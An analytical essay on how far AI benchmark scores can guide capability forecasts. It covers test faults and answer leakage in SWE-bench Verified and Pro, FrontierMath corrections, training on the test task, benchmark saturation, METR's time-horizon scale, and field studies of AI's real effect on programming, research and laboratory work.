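OpenAI created SWE-bench Verified in 2024 by having three experts review each of 1,699 coding problems and keeping 500 that seemed sound. A model gets a description of a bug and the code as it was before programmers fixed it. The model's fix must pass hidden tests, some of which check the repair while others check that everything else still works.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 of the benchmark's problems that the company's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious faults in about 82 of them (59.4%).

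In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests require details that a correct fix doesn't need. One test requires a function called "get_annotation", a name that isn't in the problem description, so a working fix that uses another name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the description doesn't require. One description covers a single bug in a mathematics library, but the tests also cover two other bugs that programmers had fixed at the same time. Another 5.1% have other faults.

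OpenAI audited only problems that its o3 model often failed, where faults are more likely, so the 59.4% error rate doesn't apply to the whole benchmark. If the other 362 problems have no such faults, the overall rate is 82 out of 500, or about 16%. This assumption is reasonable, because o3 probably couldn't have solved those problems consistently if their tests rejected most correct fixes.

Even 16% is higher than an earlier estimate by Brand and Denain (2025), who put the error rate for the whole set at 5% to 10% in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for Epoch AI. They based this on 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five leading systems had solved, 14 of which they judged invalid. OpenAI may have found more faults because it used more reviewers and had many failed attempts to examine. Brand and Denain also note that scores can be too high, because a fix can pass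 all the tests and still introduce a new bug. In *SWE-bench Verified*, Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

An error rate of 16% would put the ceiling at about 84%. According to OpenAI, the best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, which seemed like a slowdown. That is a gain of 0.35 in log-odds if the ceiling is 100%, but 1.25 if the ceiling is 83.6%. The apparent slowdown may therefore have been rapid progress towards a ceiling that nobody had noticed.

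### Answers that models had already seen

Leaked answers could also explain the same six-point rise. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these problems require a parameter called "edit_only", which the problem description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had added this parameter in about version 4.1, and it correctly predicted that the hidden tests would check for it.

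OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every problem, trying different prompts for up to 15 turns. Each of the three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the description for some problems. In one case, Gemini needed only the problem's identification code. For the clearest cases, a second model checked that GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much.

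This shows that all three models had seen some of the problems in training, but OpenAI doesn't report how many they had seen or how much this raised their scores. The leaks are unsurprising, since the code, bug reports and fixes have all been public for years. Brand and Denain had already warned that nearly half of the problems come from Django and that half date from 2020 or earlier.

The 31 nearly impossible problems are worth 6.2 points on the full benchmark. If leaked information added that much to the score of 80.9% and nothing to the earlier 74.9%, there was no real progress in those six months. This assumption is extreme, because the earlier model had probably seen leaked answers too. But under the two explanations, the real gain could be anywhere from zero to more than three times the apparent gain, and we can't tell from the scores alone which explanation is closer to the truth.

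The share of problems that at least one model has solved is a safe lower limit for a benchmark's ceiling only if the answers haven't leaked. A model that remembers the original fix can pass a test that rejects every other correct solution. Epoch AI pointed out that 87% of the problems had been solved by at least one model, but because of leaks, this doesn't by itself rule out the 84% ceiling described earlier.

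A model can also find an answer during the test itself. To prevent this, Epoch AI blocks internet access and deletes each project's later history, which contains the human fix.

Scores can also rise because testers improve their setup, as the two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3 showed. Brand and Denain measured 33% for a version of DeepSeek's R1 using their own tools, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% using different ones. When Epoch AI upgraded its setup in February 2026, scores improved significantly, so its default graph now leaves out older results. A forecaster who combined the old and new results would have credited the models with gains that came from the setup.

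### Errors in SWE-bench Pro and FrontierMath

In its February audit, OpenAI recommended replacing SWE-bench Verified with SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and seemed to have fewer leaks. It withdrew that recommendation in July 2026 in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter had flagged 286 of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks for closer review. AI agents working with a researcher judged 200 of them broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while software engineers judged 249 broken in a separate review (34.1%). OpenAI's overall estimate is about 30%.

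This estimate covers the whole public set, unlike the 59.4% for SWE-bench Verified. It could be too low, because the 445 tasks that passed the filter did not get the same close review.

Some of the broken tasks are too easy, because their tests accept incomplete fixes. The agents found this to be the main fault in 4.1% of the public tasks, and the engineers in 9.4%. If the other broken tasks were impossible, the ceiling would be between 75% and 77%. But the best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed some of them, perhaps by guessing an unstated requirement or remembering the original fix. A forecaster therefore can't find the ceiling of a coding benchmark by subtracting the error rate from 100%. For the same reason, the 84% ceiling for SWE-bench Verified is a rough estimate.

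The best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. The faulty tests were in the benchmark from the start, so they can't explain most of that rise. They could have contributed only if later models became better at exploiting weak tests or guessing hidden requirements.

A wrong answer in a mathematics benchmark's key usually caps scores more firmly, because a correct answer won't match it. In June 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* listed 135 corrected FrontierMath problems and 12 removed ones, so errors had affected 147 of the original 350, or 42%. The rate in Tier 4 was 38%, slightly lower than in the easier tiers. A month earlier, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* had reported that an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

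According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which summarises Epoch AI's announcement, the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar, as expected if the errors had affected all models similarly. Comparisons between models were mostly sound, but anyone who used the old scores to predict when models would reach 90% was assuming the wrong ceiling.

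Epoch AI keeps nearly all the FrontierMath problems private, which makes it much harder for answers to leak through the web. However, OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to some of the problems, so it could prepare in ways that other developers can't.

### Training on the test task

A developer can raise a model's benchmark score without showing it any of the benchmark's questions, by training it on similar ones. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) call this "training on the test task" in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*. They don't consider it cheating, and it can happen indirectly, for example when a developer chooses the mix of training data that gives the best benchmark results.

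They compared 56 base models with up to 70 billion parameters, split into those trained before and after November 2023. Around then, developers began to report practices such as adding question-and-answer data to pretraining. To compare the two groups at equal compute, the researchers used the formula

accuracy = r + α·max(0, log C − c) + θ·N

Here r is the chance level, C is training compute, c is the point where scores begin to rise, and α is how fast they rise. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average lead at the same compute.

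The researchers then gave every model the same additional training on similar tasks. For MMLU, this was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 mathematics problems.

| Result | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer models' lead before the extra training | 7 points | 19 points |
| Newer models' lead afterwards | Not significant | Not significant |
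| Average change in a model's rank | 4.8 places | 7.7 places |
| Largest change in a model's rank | 16 places | 21 places |

The older models improved much more than the newer ones, which suggests that the newer ones had already had similar training. As a check, the researchers trained only some of the older models on the tasks, which gave those models a similar lead. When they then trained all of the older models, the lead disappeared again.

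A further test helps separate practice from memorised answers. The standard method for ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag compares the probabilities a model assigns to the possible answers, without showing it a list of choices. Newer models had no significant lead over older ones under this method. When the researchers presented the same questions as multiple choice, the newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. Memorised answers should have given them an advantage in both formats, so they were apparently just better at answering multiple-choice questions.

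Practice also makes progress seem to begin at a lower level of compute. Among the older models, MMLU scores started to rise at about 10^22 FLOP. Training the models on 64,000 similar questions lowered that point to about 6 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly a seventeenth as much compute. A straight line fitted to accuracy and the logarithm of compute then explained 95% of the variation, up from 63%. Snell and colleagues, who finetuned models as a way to predict emergence, found a similar shift. A score at chance can therefore mean that a model hasn't learned the format of the test, even if it has much of the knowledge the questions require.

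The newer models do answer more questions correctly, but their higher scores are misleading about the cause. After the extra training, the newer models' improvement over the best earlier scores at each level of compute was only about a sixth as large. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that such practice may largely explain the differences Ruan and colleagues found in how well model families use compute. If so, estimates of algorithmic progress that use benchmark scores may count practice as better algorithms.

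However, training on 600,000 mathematics problems may have taught the older models not only the test format but also real mathematical skills that the newer ones already had. The result shows that developers could close the gap with little extra training, but it doesn't rule out a real difference in ability beforehand. The method also needs suitable training data, which may not exist for harder benchmarks, and most of the evidence comes from models that predate reasoning training.

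### Whether overfitting spoils a long forecast

The changes in rank on MMLU and GSM8K support Epoch AI's view that overfitting distorts comparisons between models. Epoch AI also argues that overfitting distorts long trends less, but that argument is strongest if overfitting stays constant. The lead that appeared after November 2023 shows that it doesn't always, and a trend fitted across that date would be too steep.

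But the effect seems to have a limit. The newer models gained little from additional practice, so they had probably already received most of the benefit. Practice can't keep adding 7 or 19 points with every generation, and a trend that starts after developers have adopted such practice should be less distorted.

Leaked answers matter more when progress is measured over a short period. On SWE-bench Verified, the best score rose from 55% to 80.9% during 2025. If leaked answers accounted for 6.2 points of the final score and none of the first, the real gain was still about 20 points. But subtracting the same 6.2 points would erase all the progress of the last six months. Epoch AI's reply therefore works well for the general direction over a year or more, but much less well for predicting when a score will pass 90%, which depends on the last few points.

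New benchmarks may go through the same cycle, because few developers have prepared for a benchmark when it appears. If they start to practise once it becomes popular, scores in the first year will rise faster than ability. Some of the 57-point rise on SWE-bench Pro could have come from such practice, but nobody has repeated Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment on that benchmark. Epoch AI acknowledges that small changes to benchmark questions often lower models' scores, which suggests that some preparation is very specific.

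### How soon benchmarks saturate

Even benchmarks with no errors or leaks can saturate. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) measured saturation on 60 benchmarks with an index that rises as the leading models become harder to tell apart. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) explains that the index uses the top five models' scores and that values of 0.7 or more count as high. By this standard, 29 of the 60 benchmarks were saturated, 14 of them with values of at least 0.9.

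Benchmarks released in the previous two years were only somewhat less likely to be saturated than those more than five years old (42.9% compared with 54.5%). *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) notes that this trend isn't statistically significant. A forecaster therefore can't assume that a new benchmark will still be useful in two years. Benchmarks with more questions tended to be less saturated, probably because they can detect smaller differences between models.

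Comparing how models reach their correct answers can reveal more about their abilities after a benchmark is saturated. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on questions that three leading older models had all answered correctly, which it treated as saturated. A judge model compared pairs of correct solutions to these questions, and the researchers used its judgments to predict newer models' ability on harder questions. The average squared error was 5.3 times smaller than with a simple baseline.

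That baseline was easy to beat because it assigned every new model the average ability of the older ones, which allowed for no progress. A comparison with an ordinary trend line would be more useful to forecasters. In mathematics and science, the method failed to beat even this baseline in four of ten tests on earlier periods. It also underestimated the first reasoning models of early 2025, because their solutions differed from those the method had learned from. In coding, cybersecurity and science, hiding the models' reasoning made the errors three to four times larger, which is a problem because companies with closed models don't always release that reasoning.

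### METR's time horizon

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has a scale with no fixed ceiling. It measures the length of tasks that a model can complete instead of the share it completes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) defines the 50% time horizon as the time people typically take on tasks that a model completes half the time. METR first timed human experts on a set of tasks. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, it then ran each model about eight times on each task and fitted an S-curve to the results, which can be written as

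P = σ(b·(log₂ H − log₂ T))

P is the model's chance of success on a task, T is the time a person needs to complete it, H is the model's time horizon, and b measures how quickly P falls as tasks get longer. When T equals H, P is 50%. The equation has the same form as the one behind the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is also meant to address saturation, but it measures difficulty by human working time.

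For example, if H is two hours and b is 0.6, the model completes about 80% of 24-minute tasks, half of two-hour tasks and 20% of ten-hour tasks. OpenAI's o3 had a horizon of about 110 minutes. Unlike a percentage, H has no maximum, so a forecaster can extend the trend without choosing a ceiling.

The trend depends heavily on the period measured. From 2019 to 2025, the horizon doubled about every 207 days, or seven months. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for the period since 2024. Over two years, a 16-hour horizon would grow to about 180 hours (a little over a month of full-time work) at the slower rate and about 4,700 hours (more than two years of full-time work) at the faster one.

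Other choices give doubling times in between. The forum post *METR Time Horizons* puts the doubling time for recent models at about 3.5 months, and Poleg, who charts METR's results on his website, gives about 129 days since 2023. METR corrected its method in March 2026, as it explains in *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, and the correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20%. At a doubling time of 89 days, a 20% reduction delays a forecast by only about a month, so the choice of trend matters far more.

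METR's method still has a practical ceiling, set by the length of its longest tasks. Only 5 of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, and METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, it could report only a horizon of "at least 16 hours".

If a model completes about half of its attempts at those five longest tasks, its success rate has a standard error of up to 22 percentage points because there are so few tasks. On the curve in the earlier example, an error of that size changes the horizon estimate by a factor of about three, equivalent to nearly five months of progress at the faster rate and about eleven at the slower one. Shorter tasks can narrow this range only if the curve keeps the same shape for longer tasks. If a model completed every task, the data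 would set no upper limit on its horizon.

The scale also has the weaknesses of its tasks. A faulty task can make a model's horizon look too short, and practice on similar tasks can make it look too long. The tasks in METR's original set all involve software or research, which METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) describes as an important limitation. Adding longer tasks is expensive because METR needs human completion times to place them on the scale, and a single attempt at a 16-hour task takes an expert two working days. If horizons keep doubling every 89 days, METR will have to double the length of its longest tasks equally often to keep up.

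## Studies of real work: what benchmark scores leave out

Even a correct forecast of a benchmark score helps predict what AI will be useful for only to the extent that the benchmark is representative, meaning that its tasks resemble the work people care about. Researchers can check this by giving real work to AI systems, or to people who use them, and measuring the results. Such studies now cover programming, AI research and laboratory biology. Most found some benefit from AI, but usually less than high benchmark scores would suggest.

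### How tasks get into a benchmark

Benchmark tasks need clear instructions and answers that are quick to check, and Epoch AI accepts that this tends to make the tasks artificial. SWE-bench Verified, for example, includes only problems with tests that can show whether a fix works. Almost all of them involve changes to one or two files, and most are small.

Building a new database from high-level requirements is at the other end of Epoch AI's list of software tasks, and arguably no benchmark thoroughly covers it. The builder has to decide what the database should do well, what to sacrifice for speed and which failures it must survive. Two good engineers could make different choices, so a fixed set of tests can't fully evaluate the result. A model could solve every problem in SWE-bench Verified without having to make such choices.

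SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of freelance programming jobs worth hundreds to thousands of dollars, is somewhere in between. Its tests check the finished product, so they reveal less about how to write the code. Models were already making steady progress on it in 2025. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that agents can handle more open-ended work. But in each job, a client has already decided what to build.

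In biology, how capable models appear can depend heavily on the test. Models were improving on PoseBusters, which tests predictions of how molecules fit onto proteins. But on another benchmark, meant to resemble real use, they struggled to beat chance at predicting which small molecules would bind.

Benchmark designers also look for tasks that current systems partly fail, so that scores will differ between models. Popular benchmarks therefore contain many tasks on which AI is about to improve and few on which it is stuck. On average, AI can easily improve faster on these benchmarks than across work in general.

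This selection can even make a model appear to improve when it hasn't. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 1,000 candidate questions, and the authors discard the ones it gets right. It scores zero on the remaining 700 or so, but would score about 30% if the authors ran it again. A forecaster who started the trend from that zero would mistake the difference for a large gain in capability.

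### Programmers' speed

Epoch AI cites a review of seven studies of AI's effect on software engineering. Six found that programmers worked 20% to 70% faster or produced that much more. The seventh, a randomised trial by METR in early 2025, found that AI slowed programmers down by about 20%. Epoch AI acknowledges that this trial arguably used the most thorough method of the seven.

METR recruited 16 developers from major open-source projects, who listed 246 tasks they needed to do anyway. METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI on. Those tasks took 19% longer on average than the others, with a confidence interval of 2% to 39%.

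A simple calculation shows how a capable model can slow someone down. Suppose a person would need h minutes for a task, and a model succeeds with probability p. Instructing the model and checking its work takes c minutes, and if it fails, the person does the task from scratch. The expected time with AI is then

c + (1 − p)·h

A benchmark measures the model's success rate, p, but not c, which also affects the total time. For an hour-long task with p at 80%, the total is 27 minutes if c is 15 minutes, but 62 minutes if c is 50. Experienced developers who know their own code well may often be in the second situation, because they are quick at the task and have high standards for the result.

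METR (2026) tried to update the result with a larger experiment that began in August 2025. It covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the 10 developers who had taken part in the first trial, AI reduced the time per task by an estimated 18%, with an interval from a 38% reduction to a 9% increase. Among the 47 new developers, the estimated reduction was 4%, with an interval from a 15% reduction to a 9% increase, so AI may have had no effect in either group.

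METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, and METR was paying them $50 an hour instead of the earlier $150. Between 30% and 50% said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks METR had assigned to be done without AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to record how long a task took.

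Withholding tasks from a study can have a large effect on the measured time saving. Suppose AI halves the time for a third of a developer's tasks, makes no difference to the rest, and all tasks would take equally long without AI. The true saving is 17%. If the developer withholds half of the tasks on which AI helps, the measured saving is 10%.

The first trial may have had a milder version of this problem. One of its participants writes in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study* that well-defined tasks seemed suitable, while large open-ended ones were harder to describe and were left out. He thought AI might have helped more with the large ones. Field trials can therefore leave out some of the same work as benchmarks.

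Speed is also an incomplete measure of usefulness. Some developers told METR that when they had AI, they chose different kinds of tasks or wrote more tests and documentation. In a later survey, METR (2026) therefore asked separately how much faster people work with AI and how much more value they produce. METR warns that people find such questions hard to answer accurately.

### From written code to finished software

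Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 GitHub developers to find out how much of the extra code reaches users. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. The earlier date matters because many apparent non-adopters in the later period were probably using AI privately.

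The table shows the combined effect of three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside the developer, and agents that work alone. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a proposal to add changes to a project.

| Output | Level with AI tools, relative to no AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
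| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

Commits rose by 180%, but releases rose by only 30%, and use of the software rose even less. The researchers also studied four app marketplaces, where the number of new apps generally increased but total use of new apps in their first three months didn't. A September 2026 article by MIT Sloan reports the same contrast for downloads and user reviews.

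Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern by human bottlenecks. People still have to review code, combine it with other work and decide when to publish it. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI-assisted output and the human effort at the next stage, which means that one is a poor replacement for the other. For a single stage, with equal weights chosen for illustration, the relationship is

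Y = (½·X^(−3) + ½·H^(−3))^(−1/3)

where X is the amount of code, H is human effort on the next stage and Y is the output of that stage. All three start at 1. If H stays fixed, doubling X raises Y by 21%, and even an unlimited amount of code would raise it by only 26%.

Some of the drop in the table may come from how output was measured. AI may write longer code for the same feature or save its work more often, so counts of lines and commits can overstate how much a developer has done. Release counts can understate it, because one release can contain more improvements than another, and a large project may take longer to finish than the 30 weeks covered by the main estimates. The study also leaves out companies' internal software.

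The data are observational, and developers may have adopted AI just when they were about to become busier. The researchers checked for this by examining two tools that don't use AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on commits, and adopting Docker, which packages software, was followed by a lasting rise of about 23%. Both are far below the 109% rise for agents that work alongside developers, so busier periods probably explain only a small part of the increase in commits. The 30% rise in releases is less certain, because a bias of similar size could explain a much larger share of it.

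The amount of code AI writes is a poor guide to how much it raises output. *Data from: Who is using AI to code?* (2026) reports that AI writes an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States but has raised quarterly code contributions by only 3.6%. Much of what AI writes may be code that people would otherwise have written.

### Open-ended research

Most benchmarks for AI research give an agent a fixed metric to improve. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead gave agents the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model that analyses tables is given unfamiliar data. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and one of each paper's authors graded the result.

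Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model use, additional computing power for experiments and web access. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. The organisers fixed one software bug, extended the deadline by a day and asked for clearer writing, but did not help with the research. Before the experiment, 9 of 11 colleagues who answered a survey question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

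The reviewers nevertheless rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had started with sensible ideas, similar to the original authors', but dropped the most ambitious ones after testing them on small or artificial datasets. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent, and both papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

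This result is much worse than one would expect from benchmark scores. The best reported result on RE-Bench, which is scored automatically, was already above human expert level by the end of 2025. The agents in this study had no score they could use to judge when an idea was worth pursuing or when an answer was good enough.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the work they were grading. They may also have preferred their own ways of answering the questions. Even so, most of the AI reviewing tools that the agents consulted raised many of the same objections. When Kirgis and colleagues repeated one of the experiments with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, nearly all the same failures appeared. They plan to test newer models, which could quickly change the result.

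### Novices in a laboratory

Laboratory work requires physical skills that text benchmarks can't test. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to have access to either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without instruction on five tasks that model how scientists make a virus from its genetic sequence.

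The researchers had chosen the models partly for their scores on ProtocolQA, a benchmark of questions about laboratory procedures that Epoch AI also uses in its forecasts. The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the group with AI, 4 people (5.2%) did, compared with 5 (6.6%) in the group without it.

With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it could easily have missed a real benefit. A later analysis that combined all five tasks estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, so AI may have helped people get further without helping many of them finish.

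Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks overstate how much models help novices because experts write the questions. Unlike experts, novices may not know what to ask or be able to recognise a bad answer. In this trial, the models often suggested incorrect genetic sequences and materials, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model. People who used the models more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to analyse.

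Specialists and experienced forecasters overestimated both the success rates and the effect of AI. They expected 27% of people with AI and 12% of people without it to complete the central tasks. Anyone who uses a benchmark score to predict what people will achieve with a model could make a similar mistake, even if the score is correct.

### Which gaps scaling may close

These studies point to three gaps between benchmark scores and useful work: some tasks have no benchmark, AI is unreliable, and people have to fit it into a workflow. More scaling is likely to affect each gap differently.

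Scaling may well improve AI's ability at tasks without a benchmark, such as designing a database or choosing a research question, but without a score we can't predict when. The AI reviews in the study by Kirgis and colleagues suggest that models may be able to recognise weak research before they can produce strong research. If so, developers could use the models' judgments as a training signal. But both papers in the experiment were bad, so it can't show whether the reviewers would recognise a good one.

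There is better evidence that reliability improves with time. Epoch AI cites the growth in METR's time horizons, which implies that success rates on tasks of a given length have risen. This doesn't mean that AI is close to being reliable enough to work alone. The next table shows how long models would take to go from 50% success on tasks of a given length to higher success rates, if horizons keep growing and the S-curve keeps its shape. It uses the curve from the earlier time-horizon example, which has a slope of 0.6.

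| Success rate | Delay if horizons double every 207 days | Delay if they double every 89 days |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 months | 7 months |
| 90% | 25 months | 11 months |
| 99% | 52 months | 22 months |

Scaling could therefore close much of this gap by 2030, but later than a 50% score suggests. Epoch AI expects companies to use AI first where people can easily check the results or where mistakes cost little. It considers software well suited to early use, and predicting molecular interactions poorly suited because errors there are expensive and hard to find.

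An average score also doesn't show what kind of unreliability a user will face. A model that scores 70% might solve the same 70% of problems every time, in which case people could learn which tasks to give it. Or it might solve each problem 70% of the time, and they would have to check everything.

Fitting AI into a workflow depends much less on scaling. In the earlier example of an hour-long task with 50 minutes of instruction and checking, raising the model's success rate from 80% to 95% reduces the total time from 62 minutes to 53. If the person also trusts the model enough to cut those 50 minutes to 5, the total falls to 8. More reliable models make that trust more reasonable, but people still have to change how they work.

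Better models may also take over later stages of a job. Among the first developers to adopt the coding agent Claude Code, the increase in commits grew sharply after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, which powers the agent. This suggests that newer models were driving the gains, although commits come early in the process and are a poor measure of releases. Scaling can't directly remove bottlenecks that models don't control, such as slow laboratory experiments or the limited attention of people choosing an app.

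### Testing the claim of a minimum

Epoch AI is almost certain that by 2030 scientists will have AI assistants at least comparable to the coding assistants of 2025. The results so far support this forecast. In Kirgis and colleagues' study, agents had already gone beyond helping with code and done all the engineering for a research project, though the resulting papers were poor.

Epoch AI is less certain that assistants will raise productivity in desk-based research by at least 10% to 20%. It bases this figure on randomised trials of GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, and acknowledges that the evidence conflicts. The figure looks too high as a minimum, because METR's first trial found a slowdown and the range of results in its follow-up still includes no effect. Whether the forecast comes true may also depend on how productivity is measured, since Demirer and colleagues found gains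 above 20% in releases but none in the use of new apps.

A forecast can also be too high when it predicts more than the benchmark tests. Epoch AI expects AI to "implement complex scientific software from natural language" by 2030, partly because of progress on RE-Bench and similar tests. Those tests contain well-defined problems that take people hours. Real scientific software can take months, during which the requirements change, so solving the benchmarks would support only part of the prediction. By contrast, Epoch AI's forecast that AI will answer open-ended questions about biology protocols is narrow enough to be consistent with the results of Hong and colleagues, because a model can answer such questions correctly and still not help a novice finish an experiment.

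Other findings suggest that forecasts based on benchmarks could be too low. METR's follow-up probably missed the developers and tasks that benefit most from AI. Many benchmarks give no credit for partial success, though a person may be able to finish what a model has started. Epoch AI notes that AI also makes progress in areas that lack a suitable benchmark, such as protein design. Erdil similarly objects that extrapolation misses the abilities AI has yet to acquire.

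Forecasts could underestimate progress most if AI research is automated, because that could speed up progress on everything else. Kirgis and colleagues found that agents lack the judgment for open-ended research, but they don't know how much of frontier AI development requires that judgment. Much of the work may consist of improving measurable quantities such as training speed, and agents have already beaten human baselines on some of these tasks. If such improvements are enough to speed up AI development, progress could exceed Epoch AI's forecast before agents can write a paper that a conference would accept.
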